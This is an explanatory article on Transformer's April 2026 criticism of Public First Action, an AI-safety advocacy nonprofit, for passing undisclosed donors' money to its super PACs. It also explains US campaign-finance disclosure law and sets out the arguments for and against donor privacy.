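# Transformer's April 2026 criticism of the undisclosed donors behind Public First's super PACs

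## Who the groups are and which donors they must name

In April 2026 the AI news publication Transformer criticised Public First Action in an article titled *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Public First Action is a US nonprofit that wants AI companies to be more open about what they build. According to the article, it had passed at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name to its three super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. US law generally lets a nonprofit withhold those names, so the dispute is mainly about whether a group that campaigns for transparency should have disclosed them anyway.

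### Public First Action and its rival

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, both former members of the House of Representatives, founded Public First Action in 2025. Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, served two terms, later worked at the Department of Defense and then became president of the University of Tulsa. Stewart is a Utah Republican. Mollenkamp's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* reports that at the launch they hoped to raise $50 million for the nonprofit and two super PACs, one for each party, to counter the super PACs that oppose AI regulation. By the end of June 2026, the group said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

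Their intended opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours rapid AI development and light regulation. It launched in August 2025 under the political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. Its money at launch came mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Fortune (2025) also named the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among its supporters. The network works through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones, and has its own nonprofit, Build American AI.

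Leading the Future took its method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent about $200 million on candidates of both parties, and a major bill the industry wanted then became law, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) recounts. The ads in such a campaign rarely mention the industry. They praise or attack a candidate over health care or inflation, and politicians learn that opposing the industry loses them votes. *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, which the commentator danieleth wrote soon after the launch, argued that Carson and Stewart could weaken this pressure with a smaller budget. Polls show that most voters want more regulation of AI, so a politician who can find donors on either side has little reason to defy the voters.

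That method matters for the argument over donors because both networks use it. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, found that in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, the rival AI-funded groups paid for advertisements about immigration, health care and other heated subjects, but none about AI. A viewer cannot tell from an advertisement about immigration that people in the AI industry paid for it, so the sponsor's name and the list of its donors are about the only clues.

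Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* lists Public First Action's priorities as more public visibility into AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and regulation of the most serious risks, such as biological weapons made with AI's help. The group also opposes federal preemption, a national law that would override the states' own AI laws, unless it comes with a strong federal standard. It differs less from Leading the Future on preemption than the advertising suggests. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, and Vlasto denied that his side opposes state laws as such.

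### How the nonprofit and the super PACs fit together

Public First Action sits above the super PACs in the network and raises most of the money. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in an online tracker of political spending, names Carson as the PAC's leader. Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans. The founders later added a third, Public First PAC (registered as "Public First"), which can support either party.

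Public First Action gives to the super PACs, and the super PACs can give to one another. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Public First PAC gave the Democratic committee $740,000 and the Republican one $300,000. Someone tracing the money behind a Jobs and Democracy PAC advertisement might therefore find Public First PAC on that PAC's donor list and Public First Action in Public First PAC's own report, but could not trace the money any further through public records.

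By that point the network was already spending in primaries. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent roughly $1.6 million for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and nearly $470,000 for Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running in New York's 12th congressional district. Defending Our Values PAC had spent about $250,000 for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The network's spending then grew quickly to $23.3 million in 14 races, according to Citation Needed, and more than half of it supported Bores, who lost.

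The Intercept (2026) gives two reasons why the AI and crypto networks have a separate committee for each party. Many donors will give only to one side, so separate Democratic and Republican committees can together attract people whom a mixed one would put off. The extra layer also makes the original source of the money harder to see. The first reason would be enough to explain the design of Public First's network, since a Democrat and a Republican founded it together, but the extra layer obscures the source of the money whether or not anyone intended it to.

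### What the law makes each group disclose

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of the candidates. An individual can give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election (The Texas Tribune, 2026) but can give a super PAC any amount. Much of what super PACs do is make independent expenditures, which openly support or oppose a candidate, usually through advertisements, and are not coordinated with any campaign.

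These committees grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which allowed corporations and unions to spend freely on such advocacy, and later rulings that built on it. Petry points out that eight of the nine justices in that case also agreed that the government can require political spenders to name their donors, since voters may want to consider who is paying for a message when they judge it.

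A super PAC must file regular reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them. The reports list every donor who gives more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date and amount of each gift. They identify individuals by name, address, occupation and employer, and companies and nonprofits by name and address only. The super PAC does not have to find out or report who funds an organisation that gives it money.

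Public First Action is a different kind of group, a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the tax code that exempts "social welfare" organisations from income tax. Such a group may lobby and campaign on issues without limit, and may do some election work. It files a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) covering its income, spending and payments to political committees. The public can read the return, but not the donors' names. Since 2020, Treasury rules have not required most such groups to give those names to the IRS either, although they must keep them in their own records. Until the group files its return, outsiders may not know how much it has raised. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* describes the exception, which is that a 501(c)(4)'s spending on federal elections appears in FEC filings, either in its own report of the advertisements it bought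 or in the report of the committee it gave to.

Tax regulations require a 501(c)(4) to engage primarily in promoting social welfare, which does not include helping or opposing candidates. The IRS has never defined "primarily" as a percentage. Tax lawyers commonly read it as allowing a group to spend a little under half its money on elections, though the more cautious ones advise a lower share. Gifts to a super PAC count as election work. On the common reading, a nonprofit that spends $40 million in a year could put just under $20 million of it into super PACs or election advertising, as long as the rest went to things like research, lobbying and public education.

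A restricted donation, meaning one whose donor limits how the group may use it, can therefore allow the group to spend more of its other money on elections. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million that the group may not use to influence federal elections, so none of it can go to the super PACs. But when the group spends that money on educating the public, its non-election spending rises, and the half-of-spending custom then allows it to put more of other donors' money into elections.

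Under a separate FEC test, a group whose major purpose is to elect or defeat federal candidates must register as a political committee once its election receipts or spending pass $1,000, and must then report its donors just as a super PAC does. The FEC determines a group's major purpose case by case from its statements and spending. A nonprofit that did little except fund super PACs would be taking a legal risk.

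The rules change again when a nonprofit buys election advertisements in its own name, and they depend on the kind of advertisement:

- **Independent expenditures.** Once a nonprofit spends more than $250 in a year on these, it has to report them to the FEC. After a court struck down a narrower FEC rule in 2018, the report must also name people who gave the group more than $200 in order to influence federal elections. A donor to the group's general funds, who gave with no such purpose, stays off the list.
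- **Electioneering communications.** These are broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that mention a federal candidate, reach that candidate's voters and run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. They need not tell anyone how to vote. A nonprofit that spends more than $10,000 a year on them has to report the spending, but it names only donors of $1,000 or more who gave specifically to further such advertisements.

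The second rule applies to Public First Action, which the FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* page lists as a filer of electioneering communications. Much advertising is covered by neither rule. *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion* (Massoglia, 2025) gives the example of a television spot that criticises a candidate outside those windows and never says "vote against". Online advertisements that avoid such phrases are exempt at any time of year.

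A gift to a super PAC falls under neither heading. The nonprofit has not bought an advertisement, so it files no report naming its own contributors, and the super PAC reports only the nonprofit. A group that wants to keep its donors undisclosed therefore has a reason to fund a super PAC and let it buy the ads. Massoglia found that groups with undisclosed donors reported about $309 million of direct election spending to the FEC in 2012 and $43 million in the 2024 cycle, when they and similar shell companies gave super PACs $1.3 billion. These national figures are consistent with that incentive but do not prove that it caused the change.

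Critics call this dark money, meaning election spending whose original source is undisclosed. Journalists also use the term widely, although The Intercept describes it as loosely defined. Some people use "gray money" specifically for a nonprofit's donations to a super PAC, because the public can at least see the nonprofit's name.

### A million dollars by two routes

Suppose an engineer, Ann Lee, gives $1 million directly to a super PAC. The super PAC's next report to the FEC will list her name, address, occupation and employer, along with the date and amount of the donation. Anyone can search for the entry, and if she works for an AI company, a reporter will probably find it within hours of its publication.

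If Lee instead gives the $1 million to a 501(c)(4), which gives $1 million to the same super PAC some weeks later, the super PAC can still buy the same advertisements. Its report lists the nonprofit's name and address and the date and amount of the contribution, but not Lee's name. The public copy of the nonprofit's tax return shows the $1 million payment to a political committee, but it doesn't name Lee either. Shaw (2026), writing for the investigative newsroom Sludge, found that the leaders of both parties in Congress were relying on this route. In the first quarter of 2026, three super PACs close to them took in roughly $44 million through affiliated nonprofits.

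A nonprofit's gift to a super PAC is generally lawful. The Brennan Center, the policy institute that published Massoglia's study, supports legislation to require fuller disclosure but accepts that keeping donors secret does not by itself make the spending illegal. Lee has given to an organisation whose work she supports, and its officers have decided how to use its money.

The second route could be a crime because federal law forbids anyone to make a contribution in another person's name, to knowingly lend a name for that purpose, or to knowingly accept such a contribution. The classic offender is an employer who gives his staff money to donate to a candidate as if it were their own, but a nonprofit can also serve as the go-between. If Lee and the nonprofit agreed beforehand that it would forward her $1 million to the super PAC, then she is the true contributor and the nonprofit has merely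 lent its name. The filing would look the same as in the lawful case, so emails, bank records or a witness would have to establish the agreement.

The FEC has punished a group for passing another donor's money to a super PAC under its own name. In 2012 the American Conservative Union, a 501(c)(4), received money from a company called Government Integrity LLC and gave about $1.7 million of it to a super PAC, which reported the American Conservative Union as the donor. Those involved agreed in 2017 to pay $350,000 to settle the case.

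Many cases fall between that and the lawful case, and their legality is uncertain. A donor may know that a nonprofit funds super PACs, and may give for that very reason, without directing any particular sum to any particular committee. That knowledge alone probably doesn't make the gift illegal. It looks worse if a very new nonprofit receives one large cheque and soon sends a similar amount onward, but timing is only circumstantial evidence. According to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), a nonprofit only weeks old provided at least $26 million of the funding behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs, and a watchdog group has filed a complaint about it with federal authorities.

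Transformer objected to the secrecy, but did not accuse Public First Action of breaking this law. The ordinary, lawful use of the route also keeps donors secret.

The route is also common. In *“Gray Money” Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress*, Shaw (2026) counts more than 130 nonprofits with undisclosed donors that together gave at least $642 million to super PACs and similar committees through late August 2026. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, reaches the $1.4 billion total by including the nonprofits' own election spending and counting until about two weeks before election day.

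### An FEC that could not enforce its rules

From the start of 2026 to the morning of 7 December, the FEC had too few commissioners to enforce any of this. The law gives it six seats and requires at least four commissioners for serious decisions. The agency lost its quorum after President Trump fired one Democratic commissioner and two Republicans resigned. Another Republican left some months later, leaving only two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. In an April 2026 court notice, the FEC (2026) dated the lapse from 1 May 2025 and told the judge that it could not authorise its lawyers to defend the case. Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* that the Commission should ideally have six commissioners but would accept four.

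The loss affected enforcement much more than disclosure. Staff continued to receive and publish campaign-finance reports and to flag missing data and excessive contributions, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. That is why outsiders could see Public First Action's transfers. But the commissioners could not approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions, so a nonprofit that was unsure whether an arrangement with a donor was legal had no way to get an official answer in advance.

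The rules stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that a restored commission can enforce them afterwards and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. A person whose complaint goes unanswered can also sue the FEC for failing to act and, if the agency then ignores a court's order, can sue the alleged offender directly. These remedies are slow for a voter whose primary is a few weeks away. By December, the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. For a violation from early 2026, that limit would run until early 2031.

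In February, Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission, but their nominations made little progress during the midterm campaign. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate Rules Committee sent them to the full Senate on a party-line vote on 1 December. The Senate planned to vote on the evening of 7 December, and confirmation looked likely. Confirming both would bring the commission to four members, two from each party. Enforcement actions need four votes, so any one commissioner could then block a case, and the agency had a reputation for partisan deadlock even when it had more members.

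## What Transformer argued

### How the criticism arose

When Anthropic announced its $20 million gift in February 2026, most reporters, including those at Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer, wrongly assumed that the money would fund the super PACs' election advertisements. Transformer corrected the mistake in mid-April in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic had disclosed its ban on using the money in federal elections only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

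The three super PACs had by then reported $3.48 million of election spending, but FEC records showed only one contribution to any of them from Public First Action, a $50,000 payment to Defending Our Values PAC. That was equal to about 1.4 percent of the spending, so somebody else was paying for the rest. Carson had told the New York Times two months earlier that his group had raised nearly $50 million. Transformer asked the group's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, whether that meant the nonprofit's money or the super PACs', and he did not answer. He also would not say how much of the nonprofit's money could go to elections.

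Transformer thought the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First Action. The group looked like a credible match for Leading the Future because a fast-growing AI company appeared to be backing its election work. That may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who feared losing their seats if they supported regulation. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the press.

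The super PACs' quarterly reports came out the same week. They showed the nonprofit's transfers and listed six individuals who had given to the super PACs directly. Two of them worked at Anthropic: Jan Leike, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and the researcher Peter Lofgren. On 23 April, Transformer argued that Anthropic's restricted gift could not have paid for the transfers, so at least $5.5 million must have come from other donors. Public First Action declined to discuss who they were.

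### The argument, step by step

Transformer wrote the article as commentary and did not lay out its reasoning formally, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Campaign-finance law exists in large part to show voters who is trying to sway their votes.
2. For that reason, super PACs must name their donors.
3. Sending the money through a 501(c)(4) removes the names.
4. Public First Action has moved at least $5.5 million to its super PACs in this way.
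5. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.
6. Therefore Public First Action should disclose who is funding its election work.

Transformer's criticism contains two arguments. The first concerns voters' interests and relies only on the points about disclosure law and the $5.5 million. Disclosure law is meant to let voters find out who paid for an advertisement, and passing the money through a nonprofit prevents that. The same objection would apply to a group that campaigned for farm subsidies. The second argument, which depends on what Public First Action campaigns for, is that the group is inconsistent because it wants openness from AI companies but does not practise it.

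Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) explains more fully why voters might want the names. A super PAC's money can determine who can mount a serious campaign and who wins. It can also affect whether the winner later supports a bill the donors dislike. Voters who know the donors can therefore better guess what pressure a candidate will face in office. The watchdog group's concern extends to money from supporters of regulation, since it lists Anthropic alongside Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the AI donors whose influence worries it.

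The argument about voters has a gap, because Public First Action could reply that it has followed the disclosure rules. The conclusion that it should disclose anyway depends on the view that a group ought to respect the purpose of disclosure law even where the wording doesn't require it to. Transformer evidently holds this view, since it criticised the donors for avoiding rules meant to make them accountable to voters. This is a reasonable ethical view, but readers who think a group owes voters only what the law requires will not accept it.

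The demand is also narrower than the headline suggests. Transformer accepted that the usual work of a 501(c)(4), such as polling and educational events, "arguably does not have a vital need for funding transparency". It objected to undisclosed donors only when their money reaches a super PAC. By that reasoning, Public First Action would have to name only the donors who fund its election spending.

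Transformer did not suggest a method for deciding which donors to name. Gifts from many donors mix in one account, so apart from restricted donations, nobody can say whose dollars went to the super PACs. Public First could name every large donor whose gift was available for election use. Or it could ask people who want to pay for election advertising to give to the super PACs directly, as the six named individuals had done. Those donors' names would then appear in FEC reports, and people who only wanted to fund research or public education could stay private.

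### Whether the two positions are inconsistent

The charge of inconsistency depends on what Public First Action wants AI companies to reveal. Its launch announcement, which danieleth quoted, promised to "encourage AI transparency and safeguards". Stewart spoke of meaningful oversight of a very powerful technology, and Carson spoke of guarding against risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity. In February 2026 the group began sending a questionnaire to candidates for Congress, governor and state attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that it covered transparency, child protection, AI's effects on work, national security risks and legal protection for whistleblowers.

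Anthropic has been more specific about the policies it wants its money to promote. In its February statement on the gift, it called for the companies building the most powerful models, including itself, to be subject to "real transparency". When it announced a second gift in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that developers should have to test any model that could cause a catastrophe, publish what they find and let independent evaluators examine the model. It also wrote that governments should be able to check the companies' safety claims and fine those that break the rules. Public First Action need not agree with every detail of these proposals, but they show what people in this debate usually mean by AI transparency.

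The reason for the demand is that a developer may be the first to know its model is dangerous. Anthropic cited its own Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company released the model only to a limited group of security specialists so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. If another developer built a similar model and did not disclose its abilities, hospitals and power companies would not know to prepare.

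Transformer conceded that AI transparency and campaign-finance transparency serve different purposes. It wrote that the first helps the public assess tools that might be dangerous, possibly to human survival, while the second helps prevent corruption and shows people who is influencing elections. It also accepted that Public First Action exists to reduce the risks of AI, not to clean up American politics. But it argued that both kinds of required disclosure give the public a way to audit an organisation and grounds for criticising it.

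This answer has some merit. To judge an AI company or a nonprofit, outsiders need to know what the company's safety tests found or who the nonprofit's donors are, and they usually can't find out unless the organisation tells them or a law forces it to. But this similarity makes the two positions inconsistent only if Public First Action's reason for wanting AI transparency also applies to its donors, which depends on the general principle the group relies on.

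One possible principle is that anyone who makes a product that could injure many people must tell the public what they know about the danger. This would cover an AI model's safety tests but not a list of donors. A road-safety charity can demand crash-test results from carmakers and keep its own members' names private without contradicting itself. Most of the reasons that Carson, Stewart and Anthropic have given fit this principle, because they are about the risks of the technology.

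A broader principle would be that anyone who tries to shape decisions affecting the whole public should let the public see enough to judge them. This would cover AI companies, because their choices about powerful models affect people who never agreed to them, and large political donors, because they are trying to influence who writes the laws. If this is why Public First Action wants AI companies to be open, it can't consistently reject the same demand for its donors.

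Transformer's wording could support an even broader principle, a right to inspect any organisation that people might want to criticise. Hardly anyone would accept that without exceptions. Transformer itself keeps a source's name secret when it sees a good reason, such as the risk that an employer will retaliate. A workable principle would therefore be that organisations should disclose information unless they can give a good reason not to. In April, Public First Action gave Transformer no reason, saying only that it had a general policy of not commenting on donors.

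Public First Action could also point out that it is asking for a law. A group can want disclosure rules for AI companies without volunteering for rules that do not bind it, just as a person can favour higher taxes without sending the Treasury extra money. Critics making the equivalent demand of Public First Action would ask it to support a law requiring nonprofits to name the donors behind their election spending. Transformer instead wanted the group to be more open under existing law. Still, the tax comparison is only partly convincing, because super PACs normally have to name their funders, and six of the network's own supporters had complied with that rule.

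The more awkward inconsistency is between the group's secrecy and its election rhetoric. Rivera-Rodriguez told Transformer that the group was working in "an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Public First Action has also repeatedly accused Leading the Future of hiding its aims by calling for a federal standard in public while opposing regulation in private. With these attacks, the group invites voters to consider who is behind an advertisement and why. Voters cannot do that for the $5.5 million, because its donors are undisclosed. This is much closer to a contradiction than the comparison with AI safety tests, though not strictly one, since a group can object to an opponent's hidden aims or the size of its budget without promising to publish a list of donors. Transformer was right that the secrecy weakens the attack.

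Transformer also appealed to the donors' culture. The named donors had links to the AI safety community and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Both communities prize candour, so one might expect their members to want an open donor list. This is the weakest part of the article. The named donors accepted publicity by giving to the super PACs directly, and they may not resemble the people who gave through the nonprofit. The largest named donor, when asked about the arrangement, did not object to it.

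Even a proven inconsistency would have little bearing on whether AI should be regulated. If developers ought to publish their safety test results, they ought to do so regardless of who pays for advertisements in favour of it. Transformer did not suggest otherwise. But the inconsistency would affect how far to trust Public First Action. Voters and politicians rely on the group's judgement when it endorses a candidate as serious about AI safety, and without the donors' names they cannot check whether someone with a financial interest in the outcome helped to pay for the endorsement. Soon after the launch, danieleth, who supported the network, guessed that its potential donors would include early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI.

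### What the article does not allege

Transformer did not accuse Public First Action of breaking the law, and it expected other AI groups to fund super PACs in the same way. But the same article did report that, according to a government accountability group, the close ties between DREAM NYC, a New York super PAC, and Alex Bores' campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

The article objects that voters had no way to find out who was behind the money or whether donors had sought or received favours from candidates. It does not name or suggest a particular donor, or describe any such favour. The argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on any donor having done wrong, but it leaves open how much harm the secrecy did. Voters would learn little if the unnamed donors were more AI safety researchers like those already on the super PACs' lists, but the names would matter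 a good deal more if they belonged to investors with large stakes in AI companies.

### Transformer's own funders

Because Transformer criticised others over undisclosed donors, readers may ask who funds it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer, and most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy that has long funded AI safety work. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the centre's other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to head communications at the Center for Effective Altruism and is also part of Tarbell's leadership.

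Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says the publication believes AI might soon reshape society and could pose risks on the same scale, though it does not claim to know how likely this is. It also promises that funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories, and that Transformer will disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder.

Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, the nonprofit attached to Leading the Future, thinks these connections make Transformer partisan. He raised the objection in January 2026, three months before the article on Public First Action, when Hashim was investigating another of his organisations, the Digital First Project. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that the project was legally part of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) that had paid over 75 percent of its spending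 in 2022 and 2023 to Targeted Victory, the Republican consulting firm that set it up. In reply, Leamer pointed to the Transformer staff's links with Open Philanthropy, the Center for Effective Altruism and Tarbell, and accused all three organisations of "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI".

Leamer was right about the links, which Transformer publishes, but the crusade is his interpretation. His complaint rests on the same idea as Transformer's argument about voters, that people should know who is paying for a message before they decide how far to believe it. He could make the complaint because Transformer and Tarbell name their funders. When Transformer asked him for the donors to Digital First Project, American Resolve and Build American AI, he did not provide a list.

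Other critics of the AI safety movement had raised similar concerns about Tarbell, which also pays the salaries of journalists it places in other newsrooms. One of those journalists, at NBC News, covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC disclosed that the institute was one of Tarbell's funders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the newspaper that donors had no say over the work. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, the centre described a "strict firewall" between its funding and its journalists' output.

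Outsiders can't easily verify such assurances, so the coverage itself is better evidence. If funders' views shaped Transformer's coverage of the super PACs, one would expect it to go easy on Public First Action, which wants much the same policies as many AI safety funders. But one of its articles compared the group unfavourably with Leading the Future. Transformer criticised the group again in the summer, in *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. It also criticised the industry's side in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, which questioned how OpenAI had described its relationship with that network.

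Criticising both sides does not make a publication neutral, and Transformer's worries about AI probably influence which stories it pursues. Those worries would matter more if the question were whether AI needs regulation. The transfers are on record with the FEC, so a reader who distrusts Transformer can check them independently. Transformer also runs a public tracker built from the same records and, according to its *About This Tracker*, updated every six hours.

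Transformer may have a conflict of interest, because its funders may overlap with Public First Action's donors. Both organizations draw on people who worry about AI risk. Transformer names its funders, but readers cannot check for overlap while Public First Action keeps its donors private.

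## How Public First and its donors answered, and the case for donor privacy

Public First Action has said little in its own defence. It told Transformer that its general policy was not to comment on donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said instead that the group was working to "elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards" while its opponents tried to buy the election. He did not say who gave the $5.5 million.

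Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had given $500,000 to the super PAC, more than any other named individual at the time. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Asked why he had not given to the nonprofit instead, he said the AI industry's political spending in Washington worried him and he wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can". Leading the Future had motivated him in particular. He did not say whether disclosure influenced his choice. It may not have, since a super PAC can spend an entire gift on elections.

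One Thousand Means, a newsletter, agreed with Transformer in a comment under the article and also criticized Public First Action's wider strategy. It objected that the group had funded MAGA conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republicans, and it thought that spending in contentious primaries was driving away potential allies on the left. These complaints would apply even if every donor were public, but without disclosure, supporters who dislike the group's choice of candidates can't find out which donors, if any, pushed for those candidates.

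Carson, Leading the Future and AI safety writers do not appear to have published replies to the article. It is less clear whether Stewart or Anthropic's staff responded, perhaps in an interview. On 30 June, Carson and Stewart announced the $80 million fundraising total and said $20 million of it had arrived in the previous ten days. Carson said every dollar was a signal to politicians that they would not "stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Neither man named any donors in his statements in Axios. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, so the new money must have come from other donors.

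Much earlier, when the New York Times first reported on the network, its anonymous sources had linked several wealthy technology figures to it, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A representative told Gizmodo that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, which provides most of Transformer's money. If the denial still holds, it rules out the most obvious overlap between Transformer's funders and Public First Action's donors.

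Since April, Public First Action does not seem to have changed its policy of keeping its donors' names private, though it will sometimes say where its money went. On 1 July, Rivera-Rodriguez confirmed a $2 million payment to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates, after Transformer asked about it. He said Public First Action "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements. Reports running to the end of September still list the nonprofit as the source of about $7.9 million of the $8.4 million raised by the network's Republican committee, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

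Coverage just before the election is consistent with this. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, named Anthropic as a funder of the nonprofit and noted that the law does not require such groups to identify their donors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a donor to the network, but he had given $1 million directly to a super PAC, which had to report the donation.

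### Lawful and common

Cohen's remark is the start of a reasonable defence, although Public First Action has not made it publicly. The practice is legal, and Shaw found that the super PACs close to both parties' leaders rely on it. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found that the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, received $11.18 million in March 2026 from its affiliated nonprofit, One Nation. One Nation's anonymous money made up 26 percent of the $175 million the super PAC had raised since January 2025. The Congressional Leadership Fund, its counterpart for House races, received $7.5 million from its own nonprofit in March 2026.

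The strongest version of this argument is about fairness. The party leaders' groups move much larger sums in the same way, while Public First Action was a few months old and trying to get politicians to take a new problem seriously. It seems harsh to hold it to a standard that more established groups ignore, and odd to be angrier about $5.5 million than about One Nation's roughly $45 million.

But being common does not justify a practice. If voters lose something when they can't find out who paid for an advertisement, they lose it whether the money came from One Nation or Public First Action. So the party leaders deserve the same criticism, and perhaps more. The practice's legality doesn't answer Transformer's objection either, since that objection was ethical.

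Whether the arrangement is "standard" also depends on the comparison. Transformer looked at two other nonprofits active in AI politics, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI. In April, Public First Action was the only one of the three passing money to super PACs, although Transformer expected Innovation Council Action to set up its own. Public First Action's share of the funding was also unusually large. It provided about 94 percent of what Defending Our Values PAC had raised by the end of September, whereas One Nation provided about a quarter of the Senate Leadership Fund's money.

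The payment to Latino Victory Fund was more unusual. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told Transformer that it was relatively uncommon for one group to send money through another PAC with its own electoral history. Transformer had described the tactic to her without naming the groups.

The fairness argument is still valid against a critic who attacks Public First Action but excuses the party leaders. It is weaker against Transformer, which covers AI and would have no particular reason to investigate One Nation.

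### Facing a richer opponent

Another defence is that a group with less money than its rival should not be the only one to give up a lawful way of raising more. Rivera-Rodriguez's complaint about opponents trying to buy the election suggests this argument, though he did not apply it to donors.

In April, Leading the Future and its affiliates had disclosed $50 million in donations but claimed to have raised $125 million. Koltai found that by the autumn, FEC filings showed the full $125 million, all from the network's main backers. Public First Action could spend only part of its $80 million on elections.

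Some of Public First Action's donors might give only if their names stayed private. If so, the group would lose their money by naming its donors, while Leading the Future would lose nothing. A member of Congress deciding whether to vote for an AI safety bill would then see less money available to defend a yes vote and as much as before to punish one. Someone who believes that unregulated AI could cause a catastrophe might reasonably accept some secrecy to prevent that.

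The commentator danieleth made a related argument when the network launched. He thought Public First would have a "social mandate" to match Leading the Future's spending, because Leading the Future had come first and was pushing policies that most voters opposed. This was months before the dispute over donors, and he did not say whether the money should be anonymous.

The comparison with Leading the Future also weakens Public First Action's case, because the rival's main super PAC raises its money from named donors. If Public First Action stopped using anonymous money in elections, it would be matching that committee rather than giving up an advantage the committee has. Being so easy to identify had also hurt Leading the Future. danieleth noted that its first target, Alex Bores, was already campaigning on the group's opposition to him. Public First Action's unnamed donors were safe from that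 kind of attack.

Only the group and its donors could know how much money it would lose if it named them. Cohen, Amodei and others gave under their own names, so fear of publicity did not stop everyone. Most of the nonprofit's donors may have chosen it because they also wanted to pay for research and public education, and may not mind being named. But one very large donor might have left.

Public First Action also may not have needed to match its rival's budget. Transformer reported that Carson has always conceded that his side had a fraction of Leading the Future's money, but told people it did not need as much because the public agreed with it. A smaller budget might also be enough because, according to danieleth, the first advertisements in a primary make an unknown candidate familiar to voters and later ones do less. By Koltai's count, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out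 only about $52 million shortly before the election. The unspent money still mattered, since politicians might fear that it would be spent against them in the next race. But if public support was Public First's main advantage, it had more to lose than its rival from looking secretive.

The argument also applies only when a group discloses its donors alone. At a 2021 Senate hearing on anonymous money and the courts, Ben Jealous, a former president of the civil rights organisation NAACP, called for "bilateral disarmament", a disclosure law binding both sides. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules that would also cover AI money. It estimates that AI developers and a few of the industry's leading figures gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. If a law bound both networks, neither could gain an advantage by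 hiding its donors, so a group that stays silent only because its rival might benefit should welcome such a law.

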